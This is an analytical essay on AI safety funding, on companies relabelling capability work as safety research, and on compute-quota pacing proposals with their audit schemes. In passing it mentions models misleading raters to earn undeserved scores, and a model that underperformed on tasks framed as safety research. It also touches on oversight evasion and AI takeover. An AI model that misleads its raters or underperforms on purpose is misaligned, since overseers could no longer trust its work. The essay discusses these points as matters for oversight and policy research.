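Christiano defended research on human feedback in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need a basic method that works before they can study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't judge. He also thought the research had done little to speed up AI, because companies could have made models almost as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and somebody would soon have developed training with human feedback anyway. Withholding it, he argued,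 might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress might then have sped up more abruptly. He did not claim that all research on human feedback helps safety.

Critics, including some people who make grants for alignment research, reply that the method helped turn language models into products that people would pay for, which drew money into building stronger models. They also say that the method can hide problems, because it rewards answers that people rate highly, whether or not the answers are good. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered money for research on this problem, including models that mislead raters into giving undeserved scores.

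Much of the disagreement is about what companies would have done without the research. Ouyang's team also tested models trained only to imitate good answers. People preferred these to the original GPT-3, but liked the models trained on human feedback best. Christiano's alternative would therefore have delivered some of the improvement, though perhaps less than he suggests. His point about timing is harder to test, because nobody can observe when another company would have developed the method.

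This dispute is about capability spillover, since Christiano's team was working on a real safety problem. A 2026 proposal to improve a chatbot's ratings with the same method would deserve more suspicion, because companies now do this as ordinary product development. A funder that still uses an old list of safety topics could pay for such a proposal.

### Interpretability, evaluations and automated research

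Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Their methods might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but might also show developers how to make models perform better. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker calls most interpretability research harmful to fund. The grantmaker expects it to help people build dangerous systems before it helps them make those systems safe.

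This is a prediction, and the grantmaker gives no example of a capability advance that came from interpretability. Open Philanthropy observed in 2025 that practical uses of interpretability had so far been limited, which suggests that the spillover had been limited too. But it also prioritized research on practical uses, including steering models and drawing out their abilities. If that research succeeds, both the safety benefit and the spillover should grow.

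Safety funders also pay for capability evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy prefers tests of specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general programming skill. Government safety institutes in Britain and the United States used tests funded through an earlier call for proposals to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

However, developers can also use a difficult test as a target. Open Philanthropy cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, as an example of a challenging test, but noted that OpenAI had access to the benchmark when it reported a high score for its o3 model. A funder can reduce this problem by keeping some questions private, but it can't withhold general findings in the same way. For example, Open Philanthropy asked how much each additional dollar spent on different methods would improve a trained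 model. Evaluators need the answer to judge how dangerous a model could become, but a company could also use it to decide where to invest. The anonymous grantmaker therefore mostly avoids funding evaluations as well, adding that evaluations can provide warning of a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it.

Automated safety research may be the hardest case. An AI system that can plan and run safety experiments can probably run capability experiments too. Open Philanthropy, in its second call, treats the ability to do AI research as a danger worth testing for. The main argument for funding such systems is that companies will automate capability research regardless, and safety research done by hand would then fall behind. The anonymous grantmaker accepts a narrow version of this argument. They are interested in automated research on theory that might apply to superintelligence, but not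 in systems that only automate incremental experiments.

Thinking Machines suggests testing for a similar problem in computer security by training a model in defensive skills and measuring how much it improves at both defence and attack. A funder could adapt this test to research tools by lending a tool to a safety team and a capability team and comparing how much it speeds up each team's work. The result would depend on the teams, but would be better evidence than the applicant's description of the tool's purpose.

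### How funders screen proposals

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's first call submitted a 300-word summary, followed by a research plan, a timeline and a budget if a grantmaker was interested. These and a short video call were usually enough for a small grant, while larger grants required more discussion. 80,000 Hours says that grantmakers also consult neutral experts and the applicant's former colleagues, because applicants may slant the information they provide.

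In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell describes two and a half years of grantmaking at Coefficient. A grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and shrink another, or release the second half of the money only after the applicant reaches agreed milestones. Hazell met some "grifters", though fewer than expected. Small first grants limit how much a funder can lose to them. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a training programme that had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient could watch the programme develop before giving more. It is now called MATS and trains around 100 people at a time.

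Some funders also ask whether a project might do harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. The organisations had no veto. Managers at other funds say they flag proposals likely to advance capability, but no fund has published a count of past grants that did more for capability than for safety.

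A foundation can reject a proposal that fits its call just because a grantmaker doubts the applicant's motives, whereas the state must pay a tax credit to every claimant who meets the legal definition. Grant applicants also compete for a fixed sum. In a round run by the website grantmaking.ai, 581 applicants sought a share of $1 million and 33 received one, an average of about $1,700 per application. A relabelled proposal with an average chance of success would therefore not be worth writing if it took more than $1,700 of somebody's time. In the earlier model, a rejected applicant incurs no penalty f, but competition makes the subsidy uncertain.

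This protection is weaker for applicants who know what grantmakers like. The anonymous grantmaker promises to read any application that includes the phrases "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment", which anyone can add. The phrases don't guarantee funding, because the grantmaker usually speaks to applicants first. They also prefer people whose good work they have already seen, and are willing to fund friends. A grantmaker who knows an applicant well is harder to fool about that person's aims, but may too readily assume that a friend's project is safety research.

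### Whether growth will weaken the screening

In March 2026 Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full-time. Luke Muehlhauser ("lukeprog") writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He is a managing director there and was trying to attract applicants, but Coefficient has also closed one call for proposals to free up staff.

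The workload is less alarming when measured in grants. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. At that size, $1 billion would pay for roughly 570 grants, or between 9 and 19 for each grantmaker in Hazell's estimate. However, grantmakers also have to read the proposals they reject, and 80,000 Hours says a single call can bring in 500. About a third of Hazell's time went to other work, such as advising organisations that already had grants.

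In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, another grantmaker, Marcus Abramovitch, questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He calculated that the field had one for every 28 people working in it. A Coefficient employee replied that he had probably undercounted the field, and that grantmakers also spend time creating new projects. Creating projects probably reduces relabelling, because a funder that plans a project and then looks for someone to run it doesn't have to rely on an applicant's label.

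There are already signs of lighter checks. In June 2026 Hazell wrote in the same discussion that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers were investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and decides in five days on average. Its 1,276 grants total $9.15 million. Even if a tenth of this went to relabelled work, the loss would be under $1 million, far less than a few careless decisions on $10 million grants could waste.

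More money also helps only if there are good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was surprised at how few excellent technical safety projects were ready for funding when his team looked for ones it had missed. If that is still true, a funder under pressure to spend will have to accept weaker proposals, including some from people who have only changed how they describe their work. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 forum post, warns that no philanthropic field this young has ever successfully absorbed so much money, but it doesn't give enough detail about earlier cases to support that claim. The risk of funding weak or relabelled work is greatest where funders receive many unsolicited proposals and each is large enough to matter.

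### What counts of published papers show

If funding encouraged researchers to adopt the safety label, the number of papers carrying it should have grown, and it has. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from major conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a November study of how little safety research deals with racial harm, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose over that period from 34, or 0.5 percent of papers, to 1,282, or 6.4 percent.

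Silva counts a paper as AI safety research if it studies highly capable AI systems and aims to understand or align them, or to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. A first pass through titles and abstracts selected 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal. When another language model repeated the second step, the two agreed on 85 percent of papers, but much of this agreement could have occurred by chance. The overall trend is more reliable than the exact counts, because the number of papers grew in much the same way with or without the second step.

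The two studies differ mainly in what they count as safety research. Both collections include 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety. Silva's method classed only 27 percent of these as safety, 31 percent as reliability and explanation, 32 percent as general machine learning, and the rest as ethics. Roytburg and Miller's definition is broader and includes making ordinary models more robust. Some of the papers they counted also seem to use safety terms in another sense. A researcher could therefore appear in one count but not the other without having misled anyone.

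The kind of work that Silva counts as safety has also changed.

| Type of safety research | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Approximate papers, 2020 | Approximate papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, testing or constraining models | 18% | 60% | 6 | 769 |
| Theory of how AI agents behave | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |

The number of theory papers barely changed, but their share of the total fell almost to zero as new work outnumbered them. Much of the new work involved attacking chatbots to find their weaknesses or training them to behave better. Silva found only 28 papers in six years on control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

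Some of this growth has to be real, because researchers couldn't attack modern chatbots before companies had built them. The number of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, soon after ChatGPT became popular. That timing is consistent with researchers responding to a new danger, to new money or to a fashionable subject.

Relabelling could produce the same pattern. A team that trains chatbots to follow instructions might once have called its work language processing and now call it alignment. Silva's models use only titles and abstracts, which researchers can reword without changing an experiment. Silva's rules also classify attacks on a narrow image classifier as reliability research and attacks on a language model as safety research, even if the methods are similar, so a modest change of subject can move a researcher into the safety count. That is more than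 relabelling, but the work may have changed less than the new category suggests.

An investigator could separate these explanations by following the same researchers over several years and comparing their methods before and after they began to write about safety, but neither study did this. The people judging the methods would need to read them with the safety vocabulary removed.

### What grant databases would allow

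Nobody appears to have published an audit or independent recoding of a safety grant portfolio. Such a study would be much smaller than those of climate aid. Coefficient's two funds list 232 grants for 2025, whereas Weikmans's team read the descriptions of 5,200 aid projects. Even a random sample of 100 grants would be informative. If coders rejected 20 of them, the share of all the grants that they would reject would probably be between 13 and 29 percent, assuming the coders made no mistakes.

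The public lists leave out some of the largest grants. Manifund found three missing Coefficient grants: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Together they come to about as much as everything Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund also fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. A researcher would need to save a dated copy of the list before starting.

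Other funders publish less. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not named the recipients. Manifund's *Trace* combines public records from many funders, but it can itemise only 9 percent of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A search of these records for "AI safety" might also miss Schmidt Sciences' work in the field, because the funder now runs it under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI".

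Manifund's own grants would be the easiest to recode, because Manifund publishes the proposals as well as the awards. But it had given only about $7 million in 2026 by November, and applicants who write for the public may be unusually careful. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan to collect public profiles of applicants along with reviewers' opinions of them. If the site also recorded what each project later produced, researchers could compare the results with what applicants had promised.

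For larger funders, coders would need the full proposals, since short descriptions led them to reject too many climate projects. They would also need the applicant's earlier work and the papers or software that each grant paid for, to see whether a laboratory had changed what it did after receiving the money. Rejected proposals would show how much relabelling the grantmakers had already stopped.

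The coders would still have to choose a definition of safety research. Silva's rules accept interpretability research even on very small models, while the anonymous grantmaker would reject most of it. A useful study would code each grant twice, once against the funder's own call for proposals and once against a stricter standard. Grants that failed the first test would point to relabelling or poor screening, while those that failed only the second would show that the funder and its critics define safety research differently.

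## Safety quotas and computing power inside AI companies

When an AI company reserves computing power for its own safety research, its staff decide which projects qualify, much as governments label their own climate aid. There is no separate grantmaker to turn down a doubtful proposal. Honest labelling can also mean giving up a lot, since the company could use the same chips to serve paying customers or train a stronger model.

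### Two early targets

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team studying how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20 percent. Fortune's sources were anonymous people familiar with the team, but their account fits Leike's.

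The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of the original amount is 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI relabelled other work to reach its target. It had little reason to, since no outsider checked the total and OpenAI faced no penalty for missing the target. Relabelling becomes more attractive when someone checks the total but not the work counted towards it.

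In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their target is a share of overall spending, which can differ a lot from a share of computing power. Suppose computing power makes up 80 percent of a laboratory's research costs and salaries the rest. If safety gets a third of the staff but only 6 percent of the computing power, it gets about 11 percent of the budget. A company that could choose its own measure would naturally report the share of staff.

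### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how it had divided its computing power from 13 to 20 July. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic classified its own work, and it called the estimate conservative because it did not count safety work that also improved capability as safety research, and it left out the computing power for safety classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous uses of its models.

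How a company counts mixed work could change the result a great deal. If another 10 percent of research computing power had gone to projects that served both safety and capabilities, a company that counted them as safety research could have reported 16 percent without changing any experiments. Safety classifiers are also hard to categorise. They can prevent harm, but a company that sells access to its models needs some of them anyway, so counting them towards a safety floor would partly reward spending that the company would have made regardless.

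A second figure, 12 percent, is defined differently in two reports. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12 percent of the computing power used for AI R&D carried out by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12 percent as the share of all research computing power that went to such AI-driven work. On that reading, the figure does not measure safety research. The 6 percent figure is the same in both reports.

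The safety share in a single week can also be unusual. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computing power for research, 6 of them for safety. If it finishes a large training run and the total falls to 60, the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although safety researchers still have 6 units.

Safety research's share of all computing power is smaller than 6 percent, because that figure leaves out the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group, used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If the split was the same in July 2026, safety research took about 3.6 percent of the total. Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of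 that was research, safety's share would be about 4.4 percent. Both estimates are rough because they apply a split of annual costs to one week's use of chips.

Anthropic cautions that the share of computing power used for safety research does not measure its whole effort on safety, because such research usually needs far less computing power than training a leading model. This is reasonable, since a researcher who reads a model's answers for signs of deception may use very few chips. A high minimum share could therefore push companies towards safety projects that use many chips, whether or not those are the most useful.

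Anthropic still had a reason to choose this measure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips and the hours they run far more easily than good ideas. But the inspector can't tell from the hours what the work was for, and IT之家 notes that there is still no common method for comparing laboratories and no independent checking of the comparisons.

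Anthropic had no minimum to meet, so it lost little by leaving mixed projects out of its estimate. This makes the estimate a useful starting point. But if a government required companies to use 20 percent of their computing power for safety research, whether mixed projects counted could determine whether Anthropic had to take chips away from its next model.

### Counting what companies publish

Outsiders can read what an AI company publishes, but they can't see how it uses its chips. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. He counted a publication as safety research if the probability of safety rounded to 1, then fitted a curve to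 safety research's share of each company's publications over time.

OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's had clearly fallen. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. The differences between companies were less certain, because the 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

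Finke questioned what the count measured. It gave a short announcement the same weight as a year's research, and a paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page. The fall at Anthropic could also have come from its product teams publishing more. Finke suggested counting research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors or another measure of effort.

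Readers found further problems with the count. It had missed the separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that leading laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected laboratories to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader who raised the objection thought only inside information could answer the question.

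Secrecy about capability research could make a company look far more focused on safety than it is. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and only 10 of the other 90, safety makes up 44 percent of its publications. A count that misses a safety blog understates safety's share, so the count could be wrong in either direction. It can't be used to confirm or correct Anthropic's 6 percent, and a company that expected people to judge it by its titles could easily change them.

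### A floor for published safety research

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Early the next month, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop and proposes policies, set out several ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one option, a company would use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for capability research. The company could also meet the 25 percent minimum by donating computing power to independent safety nonprofits.

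The customer floor is easier to check, because auditors can see whether a request came from outside the company. They would still have to make sure the company did not use its customers' activity as training data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by other people's AI systems.

The group doubts that a regulator could judge the content of work done under the safety floor. The company would know much more than the regulator, and most projects would probably mix safety with capability. So the auditors would mainly check that the company had published its results and code. A company that used the reserved chips for capability research would pay for all of that research, and its competitors would benefit from the published results. Outsiders could also notice flagrant violations.

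In the earlier model, publication lowers s, the gain from relabelling, rather than raising the cost of disguise. Suppose $10 million of computing power would produce a capability advance worth $15 million to the company if kept secret, but only $3 million once competitors could copy it. Real safety research with the same chips would be worth $1 million to the company. Relabelling would then gain the company $14 million without publication and $2 million with it.

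The company in this example would still relabel. A floor obliges it to spend the $10 million on published work either way, so the cost of the chips no longer deters it from choosing capability research. The incentive to relabel disappears only if the published advance is worth no more to the company than published safety research. This may often be true of a leading company, since its rivals have more to learn from the advance. A company that is behind its rivals has less to lose by publishing, and any company might keep most of the benefit of software written for its own unusual chips.

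Companies seem to care a great deal about keeping such information from rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If companies are this cautious, they would probably hesitate to run valuable capability research on chips whose results they had to publish.

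The same caution would make some safety research less relevant. A team that wanted to know whether the company's newest training method teaches a model to deceive people would have to reveal something about the method. It might study an older or simpler model instead, and its findings might not hold for the model the company uses. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, under exceptions approved in advance. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was still published.

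Every exception brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid, because an auditor has to decide whether the hidden code contains a capability advance. But the auditor would judge only the hidden parts. Other researchers could examine the rest and classify it independently, which nobody has yet done for safety grants.

The group would begin with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. If customers still received 70 percent, capability research would officially get 25 percent, and complete relabelling would raise its actual share to 30 percent. The government would then adjust the publication rules until the reserved chips produced safety progress without much capability progress, before raising the floor to something like 25 percent. If Anthropic's safety research takes about 4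 percent of its total computing power, the company could meet a 5 percent floor with little more safety research than it does now, but it would have to publish the work. A 25 percent floor would require about six times as much computing power for safety research as it uses now.

Publication can also make relabelling more harmful, because a published capability advance helps every company, including foreign competitors, rather than just the one that made it. A floor with publication might lead to less relabelling than one without it, but the results of each relabelled project would spread further.

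The AI Futures Project considers an alternative version competitive with its own. Auditors would check that the reserved computing power went to safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models, and adjust the required minimum to account for that gain. Researchers could then work on the newest systems without revealing them, but auditors would have to judge the content of all the research.

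### Logging and classifying every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed a system that relies on such judgements. The system's main limit applies to capability research, so a company would gain by moving work out of that category.

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research, the log would also include the code and data. For requests to a model, it would include the model used, the amount of text processed, and whether the results were used in later training. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and estimate how many chips were idle.

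Next, the company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies an outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power they used. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

In an illustrative example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's computing power when pacing begins. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the shares for safeguard classifiers and for other research each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

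Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their definition would therefore include the honest project that looks for text that teaches a model to deceive and finds text the laboratory can leave out of training. A company could not earn an exemption just by adding a safety purpose to existing work, as the laboratory did in the opening grant example. It would have to argue that the work had no significant effect on capability, which is harder for software that cuts the cost of training by a fifth.

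This rule also discourages useful research. Under a tight cap, a company would have to count the deception project against its capability allowance, where it would compete with the next model for chips. Staff might drop it for a less useful safety project that clearly had no capability benefits.

Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count doubtful work as capability research. They note that the most robust definition would include everything an AI company does, but they reject it because a company should be able to use its remaining chips for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if inspectors found their more complicated definition hard to apply.

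They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This would save inspectors a lot of work, and it suits a limit on computing power. However, a researcher might think of a better training method with a notebook and a few small experiments, and inspectors couldn't tell from records of chip use how important the idea was.

The think tank IFP proposes that, if automated research passed a carefully chosen danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to wider use of AI, new applications, or research that made further automation safer. That research could cover society's defences as well as the models themselves. These may all be good uses, but a company is more likely to have an existing project that fits one of these broad categories than one that fits a narrow definition of safety research.

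### What auditors could miss

The random sample would be a good check if its readers could recognise capability research. Suppose a fifth of the computing power in the non-capability category is mislabelled. The chance that a sample of 30 projects includes no mislabelled work is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. But readers rely on descriptions written by the company. If they recognise only one in five of the mislabelled projects, the chance that they notice none rises to 0.96³⁰, or 29 percent. Studies of climate aid found that short descriptions can also make genuine projects look mislabelled, so auditors would need the code and data behind each project.

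Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. A company might do some of its research on computers outside the audited system or describe capability work as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to avoid the rules. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system that no company has tested.

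An error of that size could still matter a lot. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, it would equal almost a third of the 20 percent that capability work uses in the paced example, counting customer data fed back into training. It would also exceed the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project would allow.

Penalties would also provide some protection. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later in financial reports or another channel with real legal liability. Directors who could face legal trouble over a false figure would want their own staff to check it. In the earlier model, this raises both the penalty f and the chance p of getting caught. Penalties would do less about work on a disputed boundary, because a company can sincerely believe the interpretation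 that favours it.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think that delay would be too short to prevent an AI takeover on its own, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the scheme.

### How relabelling would weaken a floor

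The AI Futures Project's numbers show how sensitive a strict quota could be. If customers get 70 percent of the computing power and a company relabels a fraction r of the 25 percent reserved for safety, the share that really goes to capability research is

5 + 25r

If r is 0.2, capability research rises from 5 to 10 percent. If r is 0.242, the rate Chen and colleagues estimated for Chinese firms that raised their reported R&D to a threshold to get a tax break, it rises to about 11 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the Chinese firms were moving ordinary expenses into an R&D account, and nobody knows what fraction AI companies would relabel under a published and audited floor.

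Spillover from honest safety research would add to this share. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent for safety has as much spillover as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. Each unit of safety computing power then does as much for capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research, while a relabelled unit counts in full. The effective share becomes

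5 + 25r + 5(1 − r) = 10 + 20r

| Fraction of the safety floor relabelled | Real safety research | Capability research | Effective capability share with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.242 | 19% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

If honest safety research also advances capability by the assumed amount, relabelling a fifth of the safety floor raises the effective capability share by 40 percent. Without this spillover, the same relabelling would double the share. The increase is smaller with spillover because honest safety research already adds to capability before any relabelling. It adds as much as relabelling a fifth of the floor would add without spillover.

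Progress wouldn't rise in proportion to computing power. Gan models the pace of capability research as

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here F is the level of capability, K is the company's total computing power and x is the share it uses for capability research. The term φ(F) accounts for better models speeding up research. In Gan's scenario ε is ½, so doubling x makes research about 41 percent faster. Suppose an advance takes 12 months when half the chips are used for capability research. With the same chips and research model, it would take about 38 months if 5 percent were used this way and about 27 months if 10 percent were. Relabelling a fifth of the safety floor would therefore shorten the delay by about 11 months if there were no spillover.

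The same rate of relabelling would hardly matter today. In the unpaced example by Dean and Larsen, capability research has 64 percent of the computing power and other research has 4 percent. If a fifth of that 4 percent were really capability research, the true share of capability research would be 64.8 percent. Relabelling at this rate matters much more under a strict floor because the company has so little official capability research. This supports starting with a low floor. However, evidence from a low floor might be too reassuring, since a company that can still do plenty of capability research openly has less reason to relabel.

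### Why spillover matters to a regulator

The chips for extra safety research have to come from either customers or capability research, and Gan studies which source a regulator should use. At full speed in the scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of the computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the most dangerous period lasts 18 months. The regulator tries to reduce the probability of a catastrophe without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months.

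Moving chips from customers to safety research gives safety researchers more computing power without delaying new capabilities. Moving chips from capability research instead also gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once capability research is finished. If customers may lose at most the equivalent of about two months' service over the dangerous period, using their chips mainly early in that period lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, or from an assumed 25 percent to 14 percent. These results depend on the chips actually going to safety research.

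Relabelling would undermine this exchange. Suppose a regulator moves 10 percent of the company's computing power from customers to safety, but the company uses half of it for capability research. Customers lose 10 percentage points and safety gains only 5. Under Gan's assumptions, capability research also becomes about 5 percent faster, which brings the danger sooner.

Gan's finding that a regulator gains more from knowing about spillover than about productivity comes from comparing fixed rules by their regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under a rule than under the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full information:

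regret = P(catastrophe under the chosen rule) − P(catastrophe under the best affordable rule)

The regulator calculates each rule's regret for every possible kind of safety research and chooses the rule whose largest regret is smallest. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, the chosen rule prevents fewer catastrophes than the regulator had hoped. But its regret is small, because none of the other affordable rules Gan tested would have done much better.

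Spillover matters more because it changes how much service customers lose under each rule, and therefore which rules fit within the regulator's limit. If safety research also makes better models arrive sooner, for example, customers recover some of the service they gave up. The regulator might then have been able to reserve more chips for safety within the same limit.

A regulator could estimate the combined effect of relabelling and spillover by watching capability progress, but would struggle to separate the two. If a fifth of the floor is relabelled and the rest has the spillover that the AI Futures Project assumes, the average reserved chip contributes 36 percent as much to capability as a chip used for capability research. The average would be the same if nothing were relabelled and spillover were 36 percent. Auditors would have to examine the projects to distinguish these cases. The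 distinction matters because stricter inspection could reduce relabelling, whereas spillover might require a lower floor or a different choice of safety projects.

### Measuring the models instead

Even if a company labelled its research perfectly, the hours and computing power it used for safety research would not show how much of that research it had done. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research, so the same hours and computing power could produce less work on those tasks.

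A regulator could limit capability by looking at the models companies produce instead of how they label their work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in loss for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

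Such a limit would make many labels irrelevant. If the laboratory in the opening example used its training-efficiency software to build a stronger base model, the loss would fall whether or not the laboratory had called the software safety research.

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A company could therefore make a model much more useful for research without lowering its pretraining loss. Combined with other tests, a limit on loss might replace a cap on capability research, but it would not require companies to do any safety research.
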